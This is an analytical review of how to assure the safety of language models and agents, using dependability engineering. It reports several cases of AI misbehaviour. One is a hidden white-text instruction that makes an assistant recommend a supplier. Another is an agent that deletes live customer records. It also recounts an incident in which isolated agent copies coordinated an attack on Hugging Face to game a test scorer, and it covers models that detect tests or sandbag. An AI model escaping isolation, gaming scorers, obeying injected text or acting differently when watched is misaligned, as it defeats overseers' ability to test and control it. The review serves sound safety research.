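All these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample from the operational profile, the distribution of demands the system will meet in real use. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using a system haphazardly doesn't produce such a sample. The hospital can come close, because it has the notes of thousands of past patients and the model will do only one job. A general-purpose model's profile is harder to sample, because its uses might range from answering tax questions to rewriting a company's software, and next year people may use it for things nobody has tried yet.

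Some users will also try to make the model fail. Suppose one query in ten million has a wording that gets round the model's safety training. A test with a million random queries would probably miss it. An attacker who finds that wording can use it every time and publish it for others, so a failure rate measured on ordinary queries puts no upper limit on the failure rate under attack. If the model can detect that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may also be atypical.

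Published error margins can hide this problem. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risky behaviour by language models that carry out tasks in a digital workspace, gives 95% intervals for its results. To calculate them, its developers drew 5,000 random samples of 76 tasks from the benchmark's own 76, allowing repeats within each sample, and measured how much the results varied. (This is also called bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to gradual deployment.) The intervals indicate how much the results depend on which tasks were chosen, but not how often a model would cause harm in an office, because the 76 tasks aren't a random sample of office work.

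The developers resampled whole groups of test cases based on the same task, because cases in a group tend to succeed or fail together. The simple formulas assume independent demands, but a hundred versions of one question provide less evidence than a hundred different questions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) adapt conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent.

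### Who decides whether an answer was right?

A test record without failures means little if nobody can recognise a failure. For some learned systems, failures are easy to recognise. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, studied a neural network that uses camera images to help an unmanned aircraft taxi along a runway. The aircraft fails if it strays two metres or more from the centre line, and a flight simulator records its exact position. The researchers could therefore calculate the probability that it stays within the limit, at least in the simulated conditions.

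The hospital's pharmacists can usually agree on a dose, but they caught only 96 of the 100 errors planted to test them. The hospital can allow for a 4% miss rate if the misses are random. Always missing one kind of error would be much more serious, because checking more doses would not reveal it. Many answers from a language model have no agreed standard to be judged against. Two sensible people can disagree about whether advice to leave a job was harmful, and the person who received it may not know for years. Developers often use another language model as the judge, and its mistakes then affect the test results.

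### Will the next version behave like this one?

Test results describe the system as it was when engineers tested it. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) write in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that, under the standard statistical methods, any change to a system or its use invalidates the earlier evidence. A developer that updates its model every few months would have to start gathering evidence again after each update.

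Some evidence from one version of a system can carry over to another, but only under strict conditions. A long failure-free record for version A can reduce confidence in version B, even if B is probably safer than A. This can happen when the assessor's opinion that B is safer comes from comparing typical systems of the two kinds. The long record then suggests that this particular A is exceptionally safe, so B is less likely to be safer still, and in the worst case B's failure rate is above the required limit.

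The problem goes away if B is probably at least as safe as A, however safe A turns out to be. This is plausible when engineers add an independent safety monitor to A and change nothing else, because B can then fail only where A would have failed. The guaranteed confidence in B rises as A's record grows, but until B has its own record, it can't exceed the assessor's confidence that B is at least as safe as A.

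A developer who puts a new filter around an unchanged language model could use this argument. Retraining is different because it can change the answer to any query, including those the old version answered safely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes further work on vehicles that change over time, including a method that combines their earlier record with prior confidence that they have no faults. A language model's developer would have trouble justifying that confidence, as with t in the earlier formula.

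A model's behaviour can also change without an update. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to rule out effects that build up over time, such as stored data that slowly alters what a system does. An assistant that remembers months of conversations could behave differently from the fresh copy that was tested.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A test with 1,000 queries can't directly reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from near misses. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a dangerous answer. They estimated the probability of a dangerous answer for each query in the test, and found that the highest probability grows in a regular way as the number of queries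 increases.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that the riskiest of 100 queries produces a dangerous answer one time in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so one time in 1,000. The logarithms of these probabilities, to base 10, are −4 and −3, so the second is three-quarters of the first. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm by the same factor:

| Number of queries | Logarithm of the highest probability | Highest probability |
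|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | about 1 in 50 |

Anyone who found the riskiest query in the last row and sent it 50 times would probably get a dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

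The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each. From tests with 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low, which is the dangerous mistake, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities was too low 72% of the time.

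The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been wrong by far more than a factor of ten. But most of the probabilities were very small, and the average absolute error was under 0.02. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one dangerous answer among as many as 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was a factor of about 20.

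In another experiment, they used 100,000 sets of standing instructions that a business might give a model, such as to act as a health assistant. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in cases where there was no warning during the test, because no instructions had made the bad choice more likely than not.

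These experiments meet the condition about the operational profile by design, because the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues don't study what happens when the two differ, or when attackers adapt to the model's replies. The experiments only partly meet the condition about judging. Most of the chemical and biological ones measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which is a poor substitute for deciding whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but still looked for keywords. The model also stayed the same throughout, so the results aren't evidence about the next version.

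Even where the conditions hold, the method gives a best estimate without a margin of error, whereas assurance needs an upper limit and a stated confidence in it. The forecasts also stop at 500,000 queries, while Jones and colleagues say deployed models receive billions a day. The forecasts are more useful as warnings. If a test of 1,000 queries leads to a forecast that one of the next 100,000 will often produce dangerous instructions, the developer has good reason to fix the model before releasing it, even if the estimate is out by a factor of ten. A forecast of low risk is a much weaker reason to release the model, because it covers only queries like those in the test and attackers will look for others.

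## What counts as a fault, an error and a failure in a learned model?

Before the hospital could report 20 bad doses in 5,000, its pharmacists had to agree on what made a dose bad. To reduce that number, it would also need to know what causes them. Dependability engineers have a vocabulary for describing failures and their causes, which a joint committee of two professional bodies began to draw up in 1980. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) published the version that AI researchers usually start from, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They expected surprises from future systems and gave HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example.

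### From fault to failure

A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering its intended service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

The hospital's trouble with kidney tests shows how a fault can lead to an error and then a failure. The fault was the design decision to have the dosing program take kidney results from the patient's notes. It lay dormant as long as the notes were up to date. It was activated when a patient's newest result had reached only the laboratory's records, and the program worked out the wrong range of permitted doses, which was the error. On the wards, the failure would have occurred when the program let the model's unsafe dose through to the patient's list. If the model had drafted a safe dose, the error would have disappeared without causing a failure when the program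 moved on to the next patient.

The word "adjudged" matters because people choose where to stop looking for causes. The hospital blamed the program's design, which it could change, but might equally have blamed the delay in copying results into the notes.

A component's failure is also a fault for whatever depends on that component. For example, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) treats the failure of a tool's server as an external fault for the agent that called the tool. An agent here is a model that acts by calling other programs, and MCP is a common standard for those calls.

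Other standards define fault, error and failure differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows one in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. A programmer's error therefore leads to a fault, which reverses the order of the first two terms in the chain.

### Eight ways to classify a fault

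Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints. The table applies them to the hospital's kidney-test fault and to an instruction that an attacker hides in a document for a model to read.

| Viewpoint | Choices | Kidney tests | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it arises | Development or use | Development | Use |
| System boundary | Internal or external | Internal | External |
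| Origin | Natural or human-made | Human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software | Software |
| Objective | Malicious or not | Not malicious | Malicious |
| Intent | Deliberate or not | Deliberate, but a bad decision | Doesn't apply |
| Capability | Accident or incompetence | An inquiry might have to decide | Doesn't apply |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Permanent until redesigned | Transient |

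Avižienis and colleagues classified faults by eight two-way choices, which give 256 combinations, and considered 31 of them likely. The classes help engineers decide which faults a system must withstand, because a defence against one kind of fault may not work against another. For example, shielding a chip from radiation does not stop an attacker.

A fault in a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, is harder to classify. It is internal and arises during development. It is also human-made in the sense that people built the training process, and the taxonomy allows for faults that faulty tools introduce. But nobody chose any particular weight, so the question of whether the fault was deliberate or resulted from incompetence applies to the people who chose the data and the training objective.

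Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish solid faults, which engineers can reliably trigger, from elusive faults, which they can't. If a query produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, the fault behind it looks elusive, even though the model's weights never change. A few safe answers to the same query don't show that anyone has fixed the fault.

### Four states and three strategies

Bloomfield and Rushby redraw the chain from fault to failure as four system states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. A fault moves the system from OK to error. An uncorrected error may lead to a safe failure, such as a train stopping, or an unsafe one, such as a crash.

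Fault avoidance uses rigorous design and checking to try to keep the system from ever leaving the OK state. Bloomfield and Rushby think it can't be the main strategy for AI because it requires an understanding of the system that nobody has. They consider current proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

Fault tolerance returns a system from an error state to an OK state before it fails. The hospital's dosing program does this when it blocks a bad draft from the model. Fault tolerance is Bloomfield and Rushby's main strategy for AI with a specific job, and it depends on safety requirements that are clear enough to identify errors.

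Failure management guides a system that is going to fail towards a safe failure and then back into service. Resilience is recovery from an unsafe failure, as when a railway revises its signalling after a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend both for new technologies where some learning by doing is acceptable. They don't think resilience can be applied directly where a failure would be irreversible, although its techniques might help people notice near misses in time.

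### Four mishaps with language models

Suppose a lawyer asks a model for precedents, and it supplies a case that doesn't exist. The fault may be in the training data, if they contain little about that area of law, or in a training objective that rewarded confident answers over admitting ignorance. It may also be a missing requirement that the product look up each case before displaying it. The first erroneous state is presumably somewhere in the model's internal activity, but the first one that people can easily inspect is the draft containing the false case. A search of a legal database would detect the error.

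A biased decision is harder to detect. Suppose a bank's model rejects more loan applicants from one district than their finances justify. The training data may record years of prejudiced decisions, and the training objective may have been to imitate them. Or the bank may never have written down a requirement for equal treatment. There may be no single erroneous score, because each refusal can look reasonable on its own. An auditor with thousands of decisions could find the pattern, but a rejected applicant couldn't. Two auditors might also disagree about which comparison is fair, and so about whether the system has failed. Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

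In the third case, an assistant summarises a supplier's proposal that contains, in white letters on a white page, an instruction to recommend that supplier. The assistant obeys. The instruction is an external fault, which can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets it in. Here the vulnerability is that the model doesn't reliably distinguish the text it is summarising from instructions it should follow. If the assistant has permission to place orders, the same vulnerability can cost the company money. The erroneous state is the assistant's working plan, which now includes recommending the supplier. A user looking at the page won't see the instruction, but a filter that examines all the text in the file might catch it.

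In a final example, a programmer asks a coding agent to clear out old test data, and it deletes the customers' records. The prompt may have been vague, the agent had permission to delete live data, and nobody required a backup. The erroneous state is a plan that treats the live database as the test one. Checking the database's name before the deletion would reveal the mistake. Resetting the agent afterwards restores its own state but not the records.

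Each case has several candidate faults. The model's developer could change the weights, while the company using the model could change the permissions. The taxonomy allows both to be faults, because several faults can contribute to one failure. But each party can truthfully point to a fault that the other could fix, so an assurance case has to state who will deal with which fault.

### What failed runs of agents look like

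In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the fault-error-failure chain to 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. For each run, they recorded where the earliest relevant fault entered, how the resulting error spread, and whether anything contradicted the error before the failure.

Wrong decisions made with adequate information started 42% of the failures. Fabrications, such as a false claim to have looked something up, started another 26%. In the larger of the two collections studied, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of all the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically an agent changed its next action but kept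 the wrong assumption behind it.

The weakness of the study is that a language model, Claude, classified the runs, and nobody measured whether people would classify them the same way. Wang and colleagues did compare their results with existing human labels for 88 runs. Those labels mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, and the fault the study identified was within one step of it in 59% of cases. Some of the disagreement is by design, because the study looked for the earliest fault. The exact percentages may change if people check the classifications, but the records cite specific steps that a reader can look up.

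Ordinary fault-tolerant systems often save a copy of their state and return to it after an error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated the error.

None of these runs altered an outside system, but Wang and colleagues describe one from another collection that did. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have left the account with the wrong name.

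### Failing without a specification

The chain starts from correct service, which often isn't defined in any document for a language model. Avižienis and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by defining failure by what the system is intended to do. A system can therefore meet its written specification and still fail, which reveals a fault in the specification. This definition works when people can agree afterwards that something went wrong, as they would about the deleted records but might not about the loans.

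*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) counts any answer as a failure if it includes something that a person wouldn't have concluded from reliable sources. The lawyer's invented case fails this test. The test is less useful for the bank, where people could consult the same accurate records and still disagree about who should get a loan.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, accepts that a complete specification is out of reach for all but trivial uses of machine learning. He replaces it with a narrower promise, written here with M(i) for the system's output on input i:

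for every input i: A(i) → G(i, M(i))

A(i) means that the input meets certain assumptions, and G is what the output must then satisfy. In the hospital, A could be that the patient is on an adult ward and G that the dose is within the correct range. Nobody can prove this for every patient, so Burton asks for a minimum probability instead:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ acceptance criterion

The hospital's limit of one bad draft in 100 sets the criterion at 99%, so a single bad dose does not by itself break the requirement. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, each bad dose is still a service failure, and a dependability failure occurs when service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A developer who reports that a model "meets its requirement" may mean only that there has been no dependability failure.

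### Faults and insufficiencies

Early attempts to extend the vocabulary mostly added new causes of failure. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), about the main safety standard for car electronics, located faults specific to machine learning in the network's layout, the learning algorithm and the training set. It found no failure modes specific to machine learning, because these faults can only produce wrong outputs for some inputs. A coding agent's command to delete a database is also a wrong output, but that description is little help in deciding what to guard against. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) found 27 of its most specific categories only through interviews. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) counts text with the wrong meaning as a failure.

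These lists don't solve the problem of repair. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code but can seldom trace a language model's bad answer to one defective weight. Retraining may prevent that answer but also change many others. The number of separate defects is also unclear, and the number of categories in a published list need not match it. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes the failures researchers observe, the categories they sort them into, and the underlying failure modes, which nobody can measure directly.

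Car makers met this difficulty when they began using machine learning to recognise what is on the road. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning departures from a specification that is assumed to be safe. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind a BMW system that drives the car in motorway traffic jams. They point out that if nobody has required a car to slow down for potholes, an ISO 26262 analysis won't cover potholes.

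A more serious problem is the standard's rule that developers must resolve every error they identify. Suppose a car must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. Werling and colleagues say that extensive testing will always find violations of this requirement. Developers can make violations rarer, but they can't be certain that the car will cope with every new combination of conditions.

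A second standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), therefore covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies". *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains the two kinds. A specification insufficiency is a gap or mistake in what people asked for, such as the missing rule about potholes. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a camera's poor view in fog. A triggering condition, here the fog, turns the insufficiency into a hazard.

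Burton fits insufficiencies into the 2004 fault-error-failure chain. Limited training data or an unsuitable design causes an insufficiency in the model, a triggering input exposes it, and the model produces an erroneous output. A safety failure follows only if later checks don't stop that output. On this account, an insufficiency is much like a dormant fault. The new standard nevertheless distinguishes the two, on the grounds that they need different remedies.

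Werling and colleagues object that using two frameworks creates extra work and may leave gaps where neither team takes responsibility. Some causes also belong to both frameworks. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside a sensor. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) still lists "output insufficiencies" alongside systematic errors.

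The distinction is worth keeping for language models because it changes what a developer has to show. A developer can show that an ordinary fault has been removed, but for an insufficiency has to show how often it causes harm and that the rate is acceptably low. The invented case is a performance insufficiency, and the missing rule about equal treatment is an insufficiency of specification. The hidden instruction fits less well because it comes from an attacker looking for the model's weak points, unlike the fog that obscures a camera's view.

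### Can anyone see the error before the failure?

Fault tolerance depends on recognising an error in time. In ordinary software, an engineer can often say what a stored value should be. In a language model, a single internal number has no agreed meaning, so nobody can tell that it is wrong by looking at it. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem with the readable parts of an agent's state, where a stored note can pass a check that it is intact and still be false.

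Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal activity represents. One of its tools is the probe, a small program that learns to recognise patterns of activity that tend to accompany, for example, false statements. By 2025 researchers were using probes to flag probable fabrications while a model was still writing. Some errors can therefore be detected before they become failures, so a product could hold back a suspicious sentence.

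The probe's usefulness depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 citations are invented, and that the probe catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would flag 18 invented and 49 genuine citations and miss two invented ones. The share of invented citations among those that pass would fall from 2% to about 0.2%, but looking up every citation would probably do better, without requiring any knowledge of the model's internals.

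Probes would be more valuable where no such check exists, as with the bank. But someone has to train the probe on examples labelled right and wrong, and people disagree about the labels for the loans. Even if a probe showed that the model internally represents an applicant's district, that information might not affect the decision. A probe that works on current inputs may also miss errors on new ones, so its miss rate needs the same kind of evidence as the model's own failure rate.

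Probes also don't provide the thorough understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for, since detecting one kind of error doesn't explain how the model works. The failed agent runs suggest a further limit, because the agents carried on even though much of the evidence against those errors was in plain text.

### When every part works as specified

All of this assumes that some component goes wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby call that a component failure, and contrast it with a system failure, in which components that each meet their requirements interact in an unexpected way. Their examples include the Fukushima accident and the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, the plane's automatic flight-control software. Some disasters combine the two, with a fault in one component setting off a system failure.

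The hospital's kidney-test problem was a system failure. The laboratory, the model and the program each worked properly, and the proof that the program met its specification was correct but didn't prevent the failure. In the 2004 terminology, there was still a fault in the requirements.

Bloomfield and Rushby think system failures often happen because engineers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, leaving out the people and organisations around the machine. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who used a hazard analysis method designed to cover this wider system. It revealed previously unrecognised hazards in a learned system for monitoring prescription drugs and in the use of face recognition in criminal justice. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI able to use natural language can become more deeply embedded in its surroundings than anyone expects. They still concentrate on failures of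 AI components, because current models are unreliable enough to cause many of them.

Wang and colleagues found something close to a system failure in one set of 58 failed runs. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the agent that coordinated the others, which ended the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. These counts come from a simple text search, so they don't depend on Claude's judgement. The filter and the script may each have worked as intended. In 21 of the 25 cases, the people who originally labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the coordinator, most often the one that browsed the web. A developer who trusted the labels would have tried to improve the browsing agent and left the script as it was.

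## Can a possibly deceptive model be treated as a malicious fault?

The hospital tested its model on 5,000 past patients and assumed that it would handle new patients' notes in the same way. That assumption would be false if the model detected signs of a test and gave better answers as a result. Here, a deceptive model is one that behaves well in tests but would behave worse in use because it responds to the difference between the two. The hospital's problem with kidney tests was easier to deal with because it still appeared when somebody checked for it.

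### What the 2004 taxonomy means by malice

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault malicious if somebody introduced it "with the objective to cause harm to the system during its use". They divide malicious faults into two classes. Malicious logic is harmful code inside the system, such as a logic bomb, which does nothing until a particular condition arises. Intrusion attempts come from outside, although they include attempts by administrators who exceed their rights.

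A fault is malicious only if a person had a harmful objective, either a developer or somebody who interacts with the system in use. A model that a saboteur had trained to misbehave would clearly contain malicious logic. But if ordinary training produced a deceptive model without anyone intending it, the fault is non-malicious on a strict reading, like any other bad result of the choice of data and training method.

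Elsewhere in the same paper, Avižienis and colleagues use looser wording. They define intruders as malicious "humans and other systems" that try to exceed their authority, and their examples include corrupt insiders and malicious software. A program can therefore be an intruder, but they were probably thinking of programs written by malicious people, so the text doesn't settle whether a deceptive model counts as a malicious fault. It is more useful for an engineer to ask which defences each classification would suggest.

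### Hidden logic, Byzantine component or insider

Research on "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a particular property so that they can study it, comes closest to treating a model as a component with hidden logic. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that writes type hints (notes in a program about what kind of data it handles) during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are harmless, and the researchers knew when the model would write them because they had trained it to do so. The experiment shows that a model can behave differently when it is being tested, but it does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour.

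A Byzantine component may do anything, including sending different messages to different parts of the system. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Avižienis and colleagues use the term only for failures that look different to different users. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes treating unreliable or malicious AI models as Byzantine components and having several models vote on each decision.

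Anthropic adopted the third reading in the subtitle of its 2025 report *Agentic Misalignment*, "How LLMs could be insider threats". An insider has legitimate access and may misuse it. The description suits agents because they need permissions to do their work.

| Reading | What it assumes | Usual defence | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious logic | Somebody hid harmful behaviour in the component | Inspect the code and control who can change it | Nobody can read the behaviour off the weights, and perhaps nobody put it there |
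| Byzantine component | The component may do anything | Use enough components to outvote the bad ones | Copies of one model may all be bad |
| Insider | The component may misuse its access | Limit permissions and have somebody else approve serious actions | The approver may be another copy |

The insider reading gives the most practical advice for controlling an agent, because a company can limit the agent's permissions without knowing anything about its weights. The Byzantine reading has the advantage of not assuming a motive. It also comes with a theorem, but one that depends on an assumption that copies of a model are likely to violate.

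### Why agreement takes 3f + 1 components

Suppose several components must agree on an action by exchanging messages, and up to f of them may be Byzantine. Agreement then requires at least 3f + 1 components in total, a classical result that deVadoss and Artzt cite.

The reason is easiest to see when messages can arrive late, so that nobody can distinguish a silent component from a slow one. With N components, the f bad ones may never answer, so the others must be able to decide once N − f have agreed. Any two groups of that size have at least N − 2f members in common. If every shared member were bad, they could tell one group to go and the other to stop. To guarantee at least one honest shared member:

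N − 2f > f, so N ≥ 3f + 1

If one of four components is a traitor, any two groups of three share at least two members, so they share at least one honest member. With only three components, two groups of two may share only the traitor.

The theorem guarantees that the honest components reach the same decision, but not that the decision is a good one. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five decision modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. DeVadoss and Artzt suppose that the fifth module is wrong, but if it were right, the vote would have overruled the only correct warning.

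A designer also has to justify f, the largest number of components that will be bad at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given model is deceptive (an invented figure), and that copies of a model are either all deceptive or all honest. The chance of having more bad components than the system can tolerate is then:

| Components | Bad ones tolerated | If the models are independent | If they are copies of one model |
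|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 5% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 5% |

Adding copies does not help here, because this is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several components fail together. deVadoss and Artzt warn about this and recommend using models with different designs, training data and suppliers. The figures in the independent column are still optimistic for such a mixture, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

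*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) raises two more difficulties. The classical methods assume that honest components behave deterministically and verifiably, but two honest copies of a language model may answer the same question differently. The methods also assume a fixed, known number f of bad components, but a compromised agent can corrupt others, so f may grow while the system runs.

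### Copies failing together at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI set the scope and could redact the report.

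OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it.

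Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, at least 480 (over 90%) joined in. Under the 3f + 1 rule, a group of 533 can tolerate at most 177 bad members, so a vote would not have stopped these agents, although they were not asked to vote on anything.

The 533 agents weren't a random sample of the tens of thousands of copies OpenAI had launched. The ones that found the message board had usually received an impossible task by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. Messages from other agents also influenced them, and one OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. Better isolation would have removed the messages as a common cause but not the shared training. The copies also didn't all act alike. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum posting of the report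 with readers' comments, includes the reasoning of an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

The attack wasn't clearly a malicious fault by the 2004 definition, since METR describes no person who wanted it. The agents fit the description of intruders much better, because they exceeded their authority. Hugging Face needed the same protection either way.

The investigation depended on a model from the same developer. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse over a thousand transcripts that were too long for people to read, although copies of that model had joined the attack. The investigators noticed no lies but say they might not have detected any. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about Anthropic's assessment of its own model. The evaluating models came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement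 may reflect shared assumptions.

### What is a clean test worth?

Suppose a company wants to claim that a coding agent keeps to its permissions in real work (C), and its evidence is that the agent passed a test (E). Suppose also that the test has the same invented error rates as the hospital's inspection, so an agent that keeps to its permissions in real work passes 90% of the time and one that doesn't passes 30% of the time. The ratio in Good's confirmation measure is again 3, and a pass again raises confidence in C from 50% to 75%.

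Now suppose that many of the agents that would break the rules in real work are deceptive, which raises the rule-breakers' overall chance of passing the test from 30% to 80%. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and the posterior probability that an agent that passes will keep to its permissions becomes 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53%. Possible deception is an undercutting defeater because it makes the test a poor reason to believe that the agent will keep to its permissions, even though the agent may well do so.

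More tests of the same kind help less than one might expect. Let d be the probability that an agent is deceptive, given that the claim about it is false, and suppose that a deceptive agent passes as often as a good one. If the outcomes are otherwise independent, the ratio after n clean tests is:

0.9^n / [d × 0.9^n + (1 − d) × 0.3^n]

As n grows, the second term in the brackets becomes negligible and the ratio approaches 1/d.

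| d | Ratio after one clean test | Highest possible ratio | Highest possible confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9 | 100 | 99% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 10 | 91% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 83% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 55% |

The last row corresponds to the 80% chance of passing. In every row, testing can rule out ordinary bad agents but can't separate good agents from deceptive ones, so the company must justify a low value of d with other evidence.

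Failure rates have the same problem. Strigini and Povyakalo's conservative formula assumes that faulty software fails with the same probability, q, in tests and in use. A deceptive model could have a q of 0 in tests and close to 1 in use. The guaranteed chance of running for any future period without failure is then t, the assessor's confidence before testing that the model is neither faulty nor deceptive. If t is 90%, a test without failures guarantees a 97% chance of no failures over an equally long period of use when the assumption about q holds. Without that assumption, the guarantee is 90%, however long the test.

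A failed test usually keeps more of its value as evidence than a passed one, because a deceptive model has reason to pass. But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model might behave badly because it detects a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. It might also deliberately underperform in a test of ability (sandbagging).

### Can models recognise a test?

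Li and colleagues gave twelve models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model questions such as whether the record looked like part of a benchmark. They scored the answers with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation record as more likely to be an evaluation than a random record from real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

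The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored best. Anthropic's lowest scorer, a Haiku model, was the smallest of its three, so size may explain part of the rise in Anthropic's scores. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025), which Li and colleagues summarise, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent runs.

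These scores measure what a model can do when asked. The choice of questions can change a score by as much as 0.08, and the real records came from public sources that may not resemble any company's traffic. Models also mention tests without prompting. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. These figures don't show a decline, because they come from different models and tests. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

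Recognising a test matters to the company only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to express awareness of a test. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this made the model more likely, in some cases, to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that training against covert behaviour reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* raises the possibility that this awareness explains part of the reduction.

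*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites contrary results. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they seemed to be under observation and when they did not. The rates differed by more than 1% in only five models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that a model's stated awareness of being evaluated has a limited effect on its behaviour.

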